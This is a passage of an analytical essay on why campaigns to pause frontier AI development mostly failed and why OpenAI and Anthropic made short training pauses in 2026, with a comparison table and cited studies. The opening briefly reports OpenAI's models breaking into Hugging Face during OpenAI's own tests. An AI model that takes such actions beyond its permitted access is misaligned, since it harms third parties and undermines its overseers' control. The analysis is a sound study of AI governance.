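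Continuing without a pause would also have been risky. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests. Nolan (2026) adds in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Some outside experts thought the July break-in had crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to halt development until it had better controls. A second break-in could therefore have drawn in prosecutors and regulators and raised embarrassing questions about that pledge.

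### What the employees signed

In "Pacing the Frontier", the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, in case the world needed to. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the text and explains that so many people could sign it because those who thought it too early to slow down could still want the option, and signing did not require any particular view of how dangerous AI was.

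Mowshowitz also relays a rough count of the letter's signatures by company on the evening of 28 July. It compares them with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, which is an inexact measure of its staff.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

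These shares are far smaller than the nine in ten OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023, and the signatories, unlike those employees, did not threaten anything. But they included unusually senior people, among them Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so it is misleading to describe it as staff forcing their employers to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter but treated slowing AI development as a decision for later. OpenAI wrote that development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, and Anthropic cited its own June research on the need for tools to do so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the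 letter still played down the danger. He welcomed the admission that society might have to buy time, but disliked the hedge in "may need" and the letter's opening promise of a better future. Mowshowitz agreed that the language was soft but thought stronger language would have attracted fewer signatures.

The order of events also makes it unlikely that the letter caused the first halt. The day after it appeared, thezvi noted that Altman had already described at least a partial halt on a recent podcast. It is unclear whether this was the pause OpenAI announced three weeks later. Employees may still have influenced the first halt privately, since those alarmed enough to sign publicly had presumably been talking to their managers.

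### Did the campaigners prepare the ground?

On one reading, the outside campaigns played no part in the pauses. OpenAI's models broke into another company, which frightened OpenAI's managers, and they stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. Companies in other industries do the same without being pushed by protests. Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars in March 2018 within a day of one of them killing a pedestrian in Arizona. The 2026 pauses fit this reading well. They followed accidents and applied mainly to the models and methods involved, and the companies made resuming work conditional on better safeguards, not on anything the campaigners had asked for.

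The other reading is that the campaigners deserve credit for the language. In 2023 they called on all the leading developers to stop together, and executives treated the idea as naive. By 2026 Altman was telling White House officials about a "need" to slow down. According to Axios, sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres led the cause before the companies' founders and chief scientists took it up. Three years of letters and protests may have made the idea familiar enough that an executive who raised it after an accident sounded responsible instead of eccentric.

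The employees' wording fits either reading. They wrote "pacing" where campaigners had written "pause", which Mowshowitz counts as one of the letter's main strengths. An OpenAI employee who signed and posts as viemccoy called it the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". This could be a radical flank effect, in which a modest request gained support because people compared it with the demand for a halt. Or the earlier campaigns may have discredited the idea, so that the employees had to distance themselves from it before colleagues would sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

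The most useful evidence for deciding between the two readings would be internal messages from July to September showing what OpenAI's and Anthropic's managers discussed when they decided to pause training. The campaigners' claim to have influenced the pauses would be weak if managers talked only about security failures, regulators and lawsuits, but stronger if they worried about how the public would see a company that kept training, especially if someone mentioned the campaigns by name.

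Drafts of "Pacing the Frontier" would help show what influenced the employees. A draft from before the July break-in would show that the accident did not start the effort, though it might still have brought in most of the signatures. Researchers could also ask signatories where they first encountered the idea of a coordinated slowdown and when they began to take it seriously. Their memories would be imperfect, and many would have known the arguments from AI safety research, some of it older than any of the campaigns. Researchers could also make a comparison with developers in countries that have had no such campaigns. If a Chinese company had a similar accident and stopped training for a similar time, that would suggest that accidents alone are enough to cause a pause.

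On present evidence, the accidents explain the pauses better than the campaigns do. The campaigns more plausibly influenced what executives said about the industry as a whole, because an accident at OpenAI does not by itself lead anyone to propose an agreement among rivals. But Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to propose one, since each would lose less by slowing down if the others had to slow down too.

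### How far this was from the 2023 demand

The Future of Life Institute had asked every developer to stop at once, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. The 2026 pauses were public, but the companies paused separately and at different times. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and its longest hold ended ten days after the announcement. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to restart, and governments and rivals had no agreed way to check.

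The pauses also had a different purpose. The institute objected to building models more powerful than GPT-4 until laboratories had common safety rules. By 2026 the developers had gone far beyond GPT-4, and they paused to repair the controls on particular systems so that they could continue. A company could do that while agreeing with almost none of the institute's argument. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had already trained the model, and the 2023 letter had not asked anyone to delay releasing trained models.

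The pauses weaken a common excuse for not slowing down alone. In 2023 Pichai said that little would come of one company stopping by itself, and the employees' letter of July 2026 described intense pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training without a promise from the other. They could do so because the stops were short and partial. In the invented example from earlier, a developer loses $500 million in sales by delaying its next model for six months while rivals carry on. If that loss built up evenly, a two-week delay would cost about $38 million, less than the $60 million that refusing would cost in the same example. A six-month halt would still be far too expensive for one company to choose.

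## What the failed campaigns had in common and where they differed

The failed campaigns' demands ranged from a permanent ban on AI development to the names of the outsiders who had tested one model, but in every case the company lost little by refusing. The table compares these campaigns with the two episodes of 2026 in which developers changed their conduct. Its ratings of the companies' losses are rough judgements, because no developer has published what it expected to lose.

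| Case | Demand | Concession cost | Disruption cost | Who could withhold something | Staff support | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Six months without training anything beyond GPT-4 | High alone, lower if all stopped | Very low | A few researchers, who threatened nothing | Three DeepMind scientists signed | No method ready | No pause |
| Military-use ban, 2024 | No military customers | Low in current sales, high in future ones | Very low | Staff and customers, but nobody organised them | No public campaign | Rule public, enforcement hidden | Ban not restored |
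| Stop AI blockades, 2024–25 | Permanent end to AI development | Very high | Low: some lost hours | Nobody | None known | No method proposed | No change |
| Google safety reports, 2025 | Testers' names, a timetable, a definition of deployment | Apparently low | Low: bad press | Legislators, who threatened no law | None known | Easy: read the reports | Google later named some testers; cause unknown |
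| Hunger strikes, 2025 | Stop work or explain it; promise a conditional pause | From an hour's talk to a full halt | Very low | Nobody | None known | No method for a halt | No meeting, no promise |
| San Francisco marches, 2026 | Promise to pause if rivals do | Low to promise, higher to keep | Low | Staff, but few took part | Some AI workers marched | No agreed method | No chief executive promised |
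| Pentagon contract, 2026 | No mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Low for surveillance wording, high for withdrawing | Uncertain, but rising fast | Customers and staff | Dozens signed, at least one resigned | Outsiders saw only extracts | New surveillance terms; contract kept |
| Training pauses, 2026 | No outside demand that matched the pauses | Low for a few weeks | High, from accidents and possible legal action | Regulators and prosecutors | Over 1,100 AI workers wanted tools for a slowdown | Left to each company | Short, partial pauses |

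The 2025 statement on superintelligence has no row because it set no deadline and so cannot yet have failed.

Whether outsiders could verify compliance does not distinguish the failed campaigns from the other two cases. Anyone could have checked Google's compliance by reading its reports, yet Google met only part of one request. OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract although outsiders could not check how the Pentagon used the models. Verification matters mainly for a joint pause, where each company needs to know what its rivals are doing.

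Staff support matches the results more closely, but about a thousand people signed the 2026 letter against Google's Pentagon deal without stopping it.

### Demands that cost too much

Developers stood to lose a lot by conceding, which explains well why they refused the pause letter's demand and Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban. It also helps explain why OpenAI reworded its Pentagon contract but did not give it up.

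Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, reached a similar conclusion about the pause letter from a wider set of disputes. They gathered 87 candidate disputes from an incident database, academic studies and the news, and kept the 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. Sixteen of the 43 disputes ended at least partly in the organisation abandoning the system. Six, including the pause letter and Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike at Anthropic, brought only symbolic change or none.

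Pi and colleagues compare the pause letter with the campaigns against facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and against Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. All three had coalitions and publicity, but each warned mostly of harm that had not yet happened, and its demands threatened something central to the interests of the organisation it targeted. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners in this position may do better to collect evidence and win procedural safeguards first.

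Campaigns that succeeded quickly faced different conditions. In the summer of 2020, protests forced the British government to withdraw an algorithm that had assigned grades to students who couldn't sit their A-levels. The harm was immediate, it was clear who was responsible, and the exam boards could use teachers' grades instead, whereas a frontier developer has no such substitute for its next model.

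But campaigners can win before any harm occurs. Apple dropped a planned feature that would have scanned customers' photos for images of child abuse after public-interest and professional groups objected. It could keep selling phones without the feature. This is only one case, but it suggests the pause letter failed more because it threatened the developers' main business than because there were no present victims.

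The companies also refused demands that would have been easy to meet, so the burden of complying does not explain every refusal. Dario Amodei could have given Reichstadter an hour, Google could have published a timetable for its safety reports, and a chief executive could have promised a conditional pause at little immediate risk. A claim that these demands were harder to meet than they seemed needs evidence other than the refusals, because otherwise it cannot be tested.

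### The price of one sentence

OpenAI could have quickly restored the words "military and warfare" to its usage policy, but it would have had to give up the customers those words excluded. In January 2024 these were mainly prospective customers, apart from the DARPA project. By June 2025 they included the Pentagon, under an agreement worth up to $200 million over a year.

Even that was less than one per cent of the $25 billion a year that OpenAI was earning by early 2026. The company could have afforded to lose the contract, but the ban would also have meant giving up later defence orders and some goodwill from a government that regulates it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows how much that goodwill can matter, although OpenAI could not have foreseen the dispute two years earlier.

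Under Luders's theory, a company with little to lose either way would probably have followed its competitors and kept the ban. OpenAI dropped it before Meta or Anthropic relaxed their own rules, which suggests that its managers already put a high value on military work the company had not yet won.

On that reading, a high concession cost explains the military case after all. This is reasonable, since companies often give up present goodwill for expected sales, but it is inferred from OpenAI's actions rather than from a record of what its managers expected.

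Conceding to a campaign also becomes harder once a company has signed a contract it can't easily leave. Google's employees protested against both Project Maven, its drone-footage work for the Pentagon, and Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract. Google could let Maven expire. Nimbus, which it shares with Amazon, is worth $1.2 billion, and Pi and colleagues report that its terms prevent the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. Opponents of a policy change therefore have their best chance before the company signs the contracts that the new policy allows.

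### Stopping a product and stopping a training run

Campaigns have persuaded many organisations to give up an AI system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms used in fields such as policing, welfare, hiring and social media. Owners or users had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly by choice but sometimes because they were legally compelled to.

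This does not mean that 60 per cent of all campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it. The software company PredPol, for example, lost some police departments as customers while selling its crime predictions to dozens of others.

Among the 40 cases, consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them, and stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to withdraw than systems on which other processes depended. ChatGPT is a consumer product, so OpenAI should be fairly vulnerable to outside pressure. But the pause campaigns objected to future training runs, which no customer sees or uses. Many businesses have also built their own software on the developers' models and would resist losing access to those models.

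Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems. Objections from users, employees, experts or the public played a part in about half of these cases. Of the 91 systems, 77 were already in use. That share is high partly because journalists seldom hear about projects cancelled at the design stage. Still, these cases give campaigners far more examples of organisations withdrawing a system in use than of organisations agreeing not to build one.

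### Nothing to withhold

None of the six failed campaigns included people who could withhold something a developer needed and threatened to do so. This lack of leverage explains the refusals better than the difficulty of the demands does, because developers also refused demands that were easy to meet. A company has no need to grant even an hour's conversation if it loses nothing by refusing.

Authors who sued Anthropic were also outsiders, but the threat of large damages gave them bargaining power. The company had used pirated copies of books for training. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that the use of pirated ones was not, and he scheduled a trial over the pirated copies. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so damages on 500,000 works could have reached $75 billion. Anthropic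 settled for at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and agreed to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it had done so.

Anthropic's settlement with the authors was a much larger concession than the meeting the hunger strikers requested, and the company agreed to it because refusing might have cost far more. But the settlement did not require Anthropic to stop training models. If the authors had demanded that, even the threat of a trial might not have been enough.

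Legal authority also mattered in a much larger set of cases. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 AI incidents in the same public repository. The researchers developed their categories by hand, then had a language model apply them to every case.

| What followed the incident | Cases out of 1,060 |
|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 541 |
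| Public outcry | 95 |
| A penalty, such as a fine or ban | 114 |
| Changes to the AI system's design | 112 |
| Discontinuation of a product, feature or dataset | 47 |

Regulators and other government bodies were involved in imposing 101 of the 114 penalties. Statements were more than eleven times as common as discontinuations, which is a good reason to judge a campaign by the company's actions rather than its statements.

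These totals cannot show how often outcry worked, because they count outcry and discontinuation separately. The language model also made mistakes. It agreed with human coders about what had happened in 87 per cent of a sample of 200 cases. Errors matter most for rare outcomes such as discontinuation. If the model wrongly reported a discontinuation in 2 per cent of the roughly 1,000 cases that had none, about 20 of the 47 reported discontinuations would be false.

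The campaigns' inability to withhold anything from developers does not explain every case in the comparison table. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 although no outside campaign had penalized them for continuing. Regulators and prosecutors might have penalized them, but the companies' own accidents gave those officials a reason to act. Leverage alone also does not explain why OpenAI gave way in the Pentagon dispute only on surveillance, the easiest demand to meet.

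### Opponents of data centres can use permits

Peculiar, a rural town in Missouri, shows how much residents can achieve by asking a local authority to refuse a data centre. In early 2024 its residents learned that Diode Ventures was proposing a $1.5 billion data centre there. The company had required non-disclosure agreements that stopped elected representatives from telling residents the details. A woman who had successfully opposed a similar project in Chesterton, Indiana, where she lived, shared her campaign materials. In October the town's Board of Aldermen removed data centres from its permitted land uses, which according to Pi and colleagues effectively ended the project.

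The residents had to convince a board that they elect. The board could stop the project whatever Diode wanted, so the residents did not have to convince Diode that it would lose more by refusing them than by giving in. They also had specific local complaints. Stop AI's members, by contrast, could delay OpenAI's employees for a few hours at most, and no official had the power to grant the permanent ban they wanted.

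If enough towns refused data centres, computing could become scarcer and more expensive for every developer. Such refusals could therefore in principle slow the whole industry, which a boycott of one company cannot do. But the cancellation of one data centre does not show that any developer did less training.

Most residents also want something different from what PauseAI wants. A developer might satisfy them by using less water or building farther from their homes, without slowing AI development. Irreplaceable, the coalition behind the October 2026 walkout, could gain allies in residents who can obstruct construction, but those residents might settle for a better-designed building.

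### Too few people

The number of participants is a poor guide to which campaigns got results. More than 31,000 people signed the pause letter and only three men took part in the hunger strikes, and neither campaign won its demand, but the residents of one rural town stopped a $1.5 billion project. A small group can succeed where a large petition fails if it has access to someone with a veto.

Research on protests against ordinary companies also gives a reason to doubt that size is decisive. *Social movements as extra-institutional entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) measured what happened to the share prices of American corporations that faced protests between 1962 and 1990. BYU News' *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reports that the size of a protest made no difference, although King and Soule had expected bigger protests to do more damage. Boycotts did no more damage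 than other kinds of protest.

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, New York Times reports of protests lowered the targeted companies' share prices by 0.4 to 1.0 per cent on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after. Longer articles had larger effects. At that rate, a company worth $1 trillion would lose $4 billion to $10 billion of its market value. The data include only protests that the newspaper covered, so they do not show that a march of a dozen people would have the same effect. Larger protests may also be more likely to be covered.

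The finding applies only partly to frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the failed campaigns, so bad publicity could not lower their share price. Google and Meta do have public shareholders, though Meta's have little power over Zuckerberg.

Boycotts sometimes win concessions, whatever their effect on the share price. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts do. It also examines American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and finds that demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more national press coverage but had no effect on the initial fall in the company's share price. The pause campaigns had plenty of both, so we would expect them to have gained mainly publicity. Companies with spare resources were better protected from market losses, so a boycott would probably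 have less effect on Google's share price.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) comes closest to explaining the Pentagon row. In that study, companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received heavy press coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. OpenAI was in that position in late February 2026, after a month of boycott publicity about its president's political donations. In 2024 it had faced critical articles but no boycott.

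The pause letter also received heavy coverage, but this may have helped the companies as well as hurt them, because reporting a warning about dangerously capable models also tells readers that the models are extraordinarily capable. A boycott over racial discrimination or unsafe products does not advertise what the company sells. This difference is plausible, but no study has measured it for AI developers.

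Publicity may also have become less effective since the period King studied. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research later quoted him as saying that companies might do better to "wait it out", because the public cannot pay attention to one controversy for long. OpenAI's silence after the February 2024 protest fits that advice.

A campaign's size matters more when its participants are employees or voters. A tenth of OpenAI's staff could not have brought Altman back in 2023. PauseAI likewise needs enough voters to worry a legislator. The small size of its marches may therefore help explain why governments have not acted, though it explains little about the companies' conduct.

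### Divided critics

The pause letter was the only campaign in the table in which disagreement among critics was prominent, and the companies could have raised the same objections even if the critics had been united.

The other rows don't fit this explanation well. Experts who criticised OpenAI in January 2024 broadly agreed that dropping the military ban was a mistake, but their agreement made no difference. PauseAI and more than 60 legislators asked Google for the same things and won at most a partial concession. The opponents of OpenAI's Pentagon contract were much less united, yet OpenAI amended the contract.

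Unity might have helped some campaigns attract more powerful allies. But Pi and colleagues concluded from their 43 cases that a strong coalition cannot make up for the lack of an enforceable legal mechanism.

### Whether companies were the real target

PauseAI's leaders would reject the last column of the comparison table as a measure of their group, because they want a treaty. Stop AI could make the same objection about its work from 2026, when its members turned to City Hall.

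This argument is less convincing for the other campaigns. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause, and governments to step in only if the companies did not. The hunger strikers and the leaders of the San Francisco marches addressed chief executives by name, and the opponents of OpenAI's military work wanted the company to turn away a customer. A campaign that targets a company can fairly be judged by what the company does, even if its organisers also hope to influence other people.

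The campaigns aimed at governments have had little time to work. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who chose to abandon an algorithm did so much faster than courts could force them to. In Idaho, people with disabilities challenged a formula that had cut their home-care budgets. Their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. They won a settlement in 2017, but the state had not fully carried it out by 2026, about fourteen years after the dispute began. PauseAI was founded in 2023, so the lack of a treaty three years later is weak evidence about whether its method can work.

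Its goal is also harder to achieve than most of the laws in these studies. The relevant policies that Johnson and colleagues found all banned the use of an algorithm, not its development. A city can forbid its police to use facial recognition without the agreement of other cities, but a country that forbids large training runs has to worry about countries that allow them.

### What eight cases cannot settle

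The table includes six cases because the campaigns failed and two because developers changed course, so it is easy to mistake a common feature of campaigns for a cause of failure. For example, most campaigns may cause little disruption, including some that succeed. If a developer quietly corrected a policy after a polite letter, few people would hear of it, and the case would be missing from the table.

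Campaigns that had leverage and still lost are also missing. Google's employees could withhold their labor when they protested against Project Nimbus, but they have not stopped it. More cases like that would weaken the claim that the campaigns failed for lack of leverage. They might instead show that what a company would lose by conceding matters more, or that companies have learned to protect themselves with contracts.

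The rows are not independent either. PauseAI appears in two of them under its own name, Michaël Trazzi fasted in one campaign and organised another, and OpenAI was a target in most. Something peculiar to OpenAI's managers could therefore look like a general rule about developers. The cost ratings are also subject to hindsight bias, since anyone rating a demand now already knows whether the company granted it.

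The largest gap in the evidence is the companies' private reasons. Chappidi and Singh supplemented their public cases with a survey of 28 people who work on AI systems. The respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that they thought should have been abandoned. Technical difficulties were a factor in 14 of these 17 projects and ethical concerns in only 3, whereas ethical concerns appeared in 81 of the 91 public cases. The survey was small, and the public cases came from a repository of controversies, which would contain more ethical disputes. Even so, managers may often drop projects for reasons that outsiders never see, and they may refuse campaigns for such reasons too.

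Researchers could test the explanations more fairly by listing every campaign against a frontier developer as it begins, including the obscure ones, so that they don't choose campaigns by their results. For each campaign, they could record the demand, estimate what the company would lose by agreeing and by refusing, and note who had threatened to withhold what before the company replied. After several years, they could compare those estimates with what the companies did.
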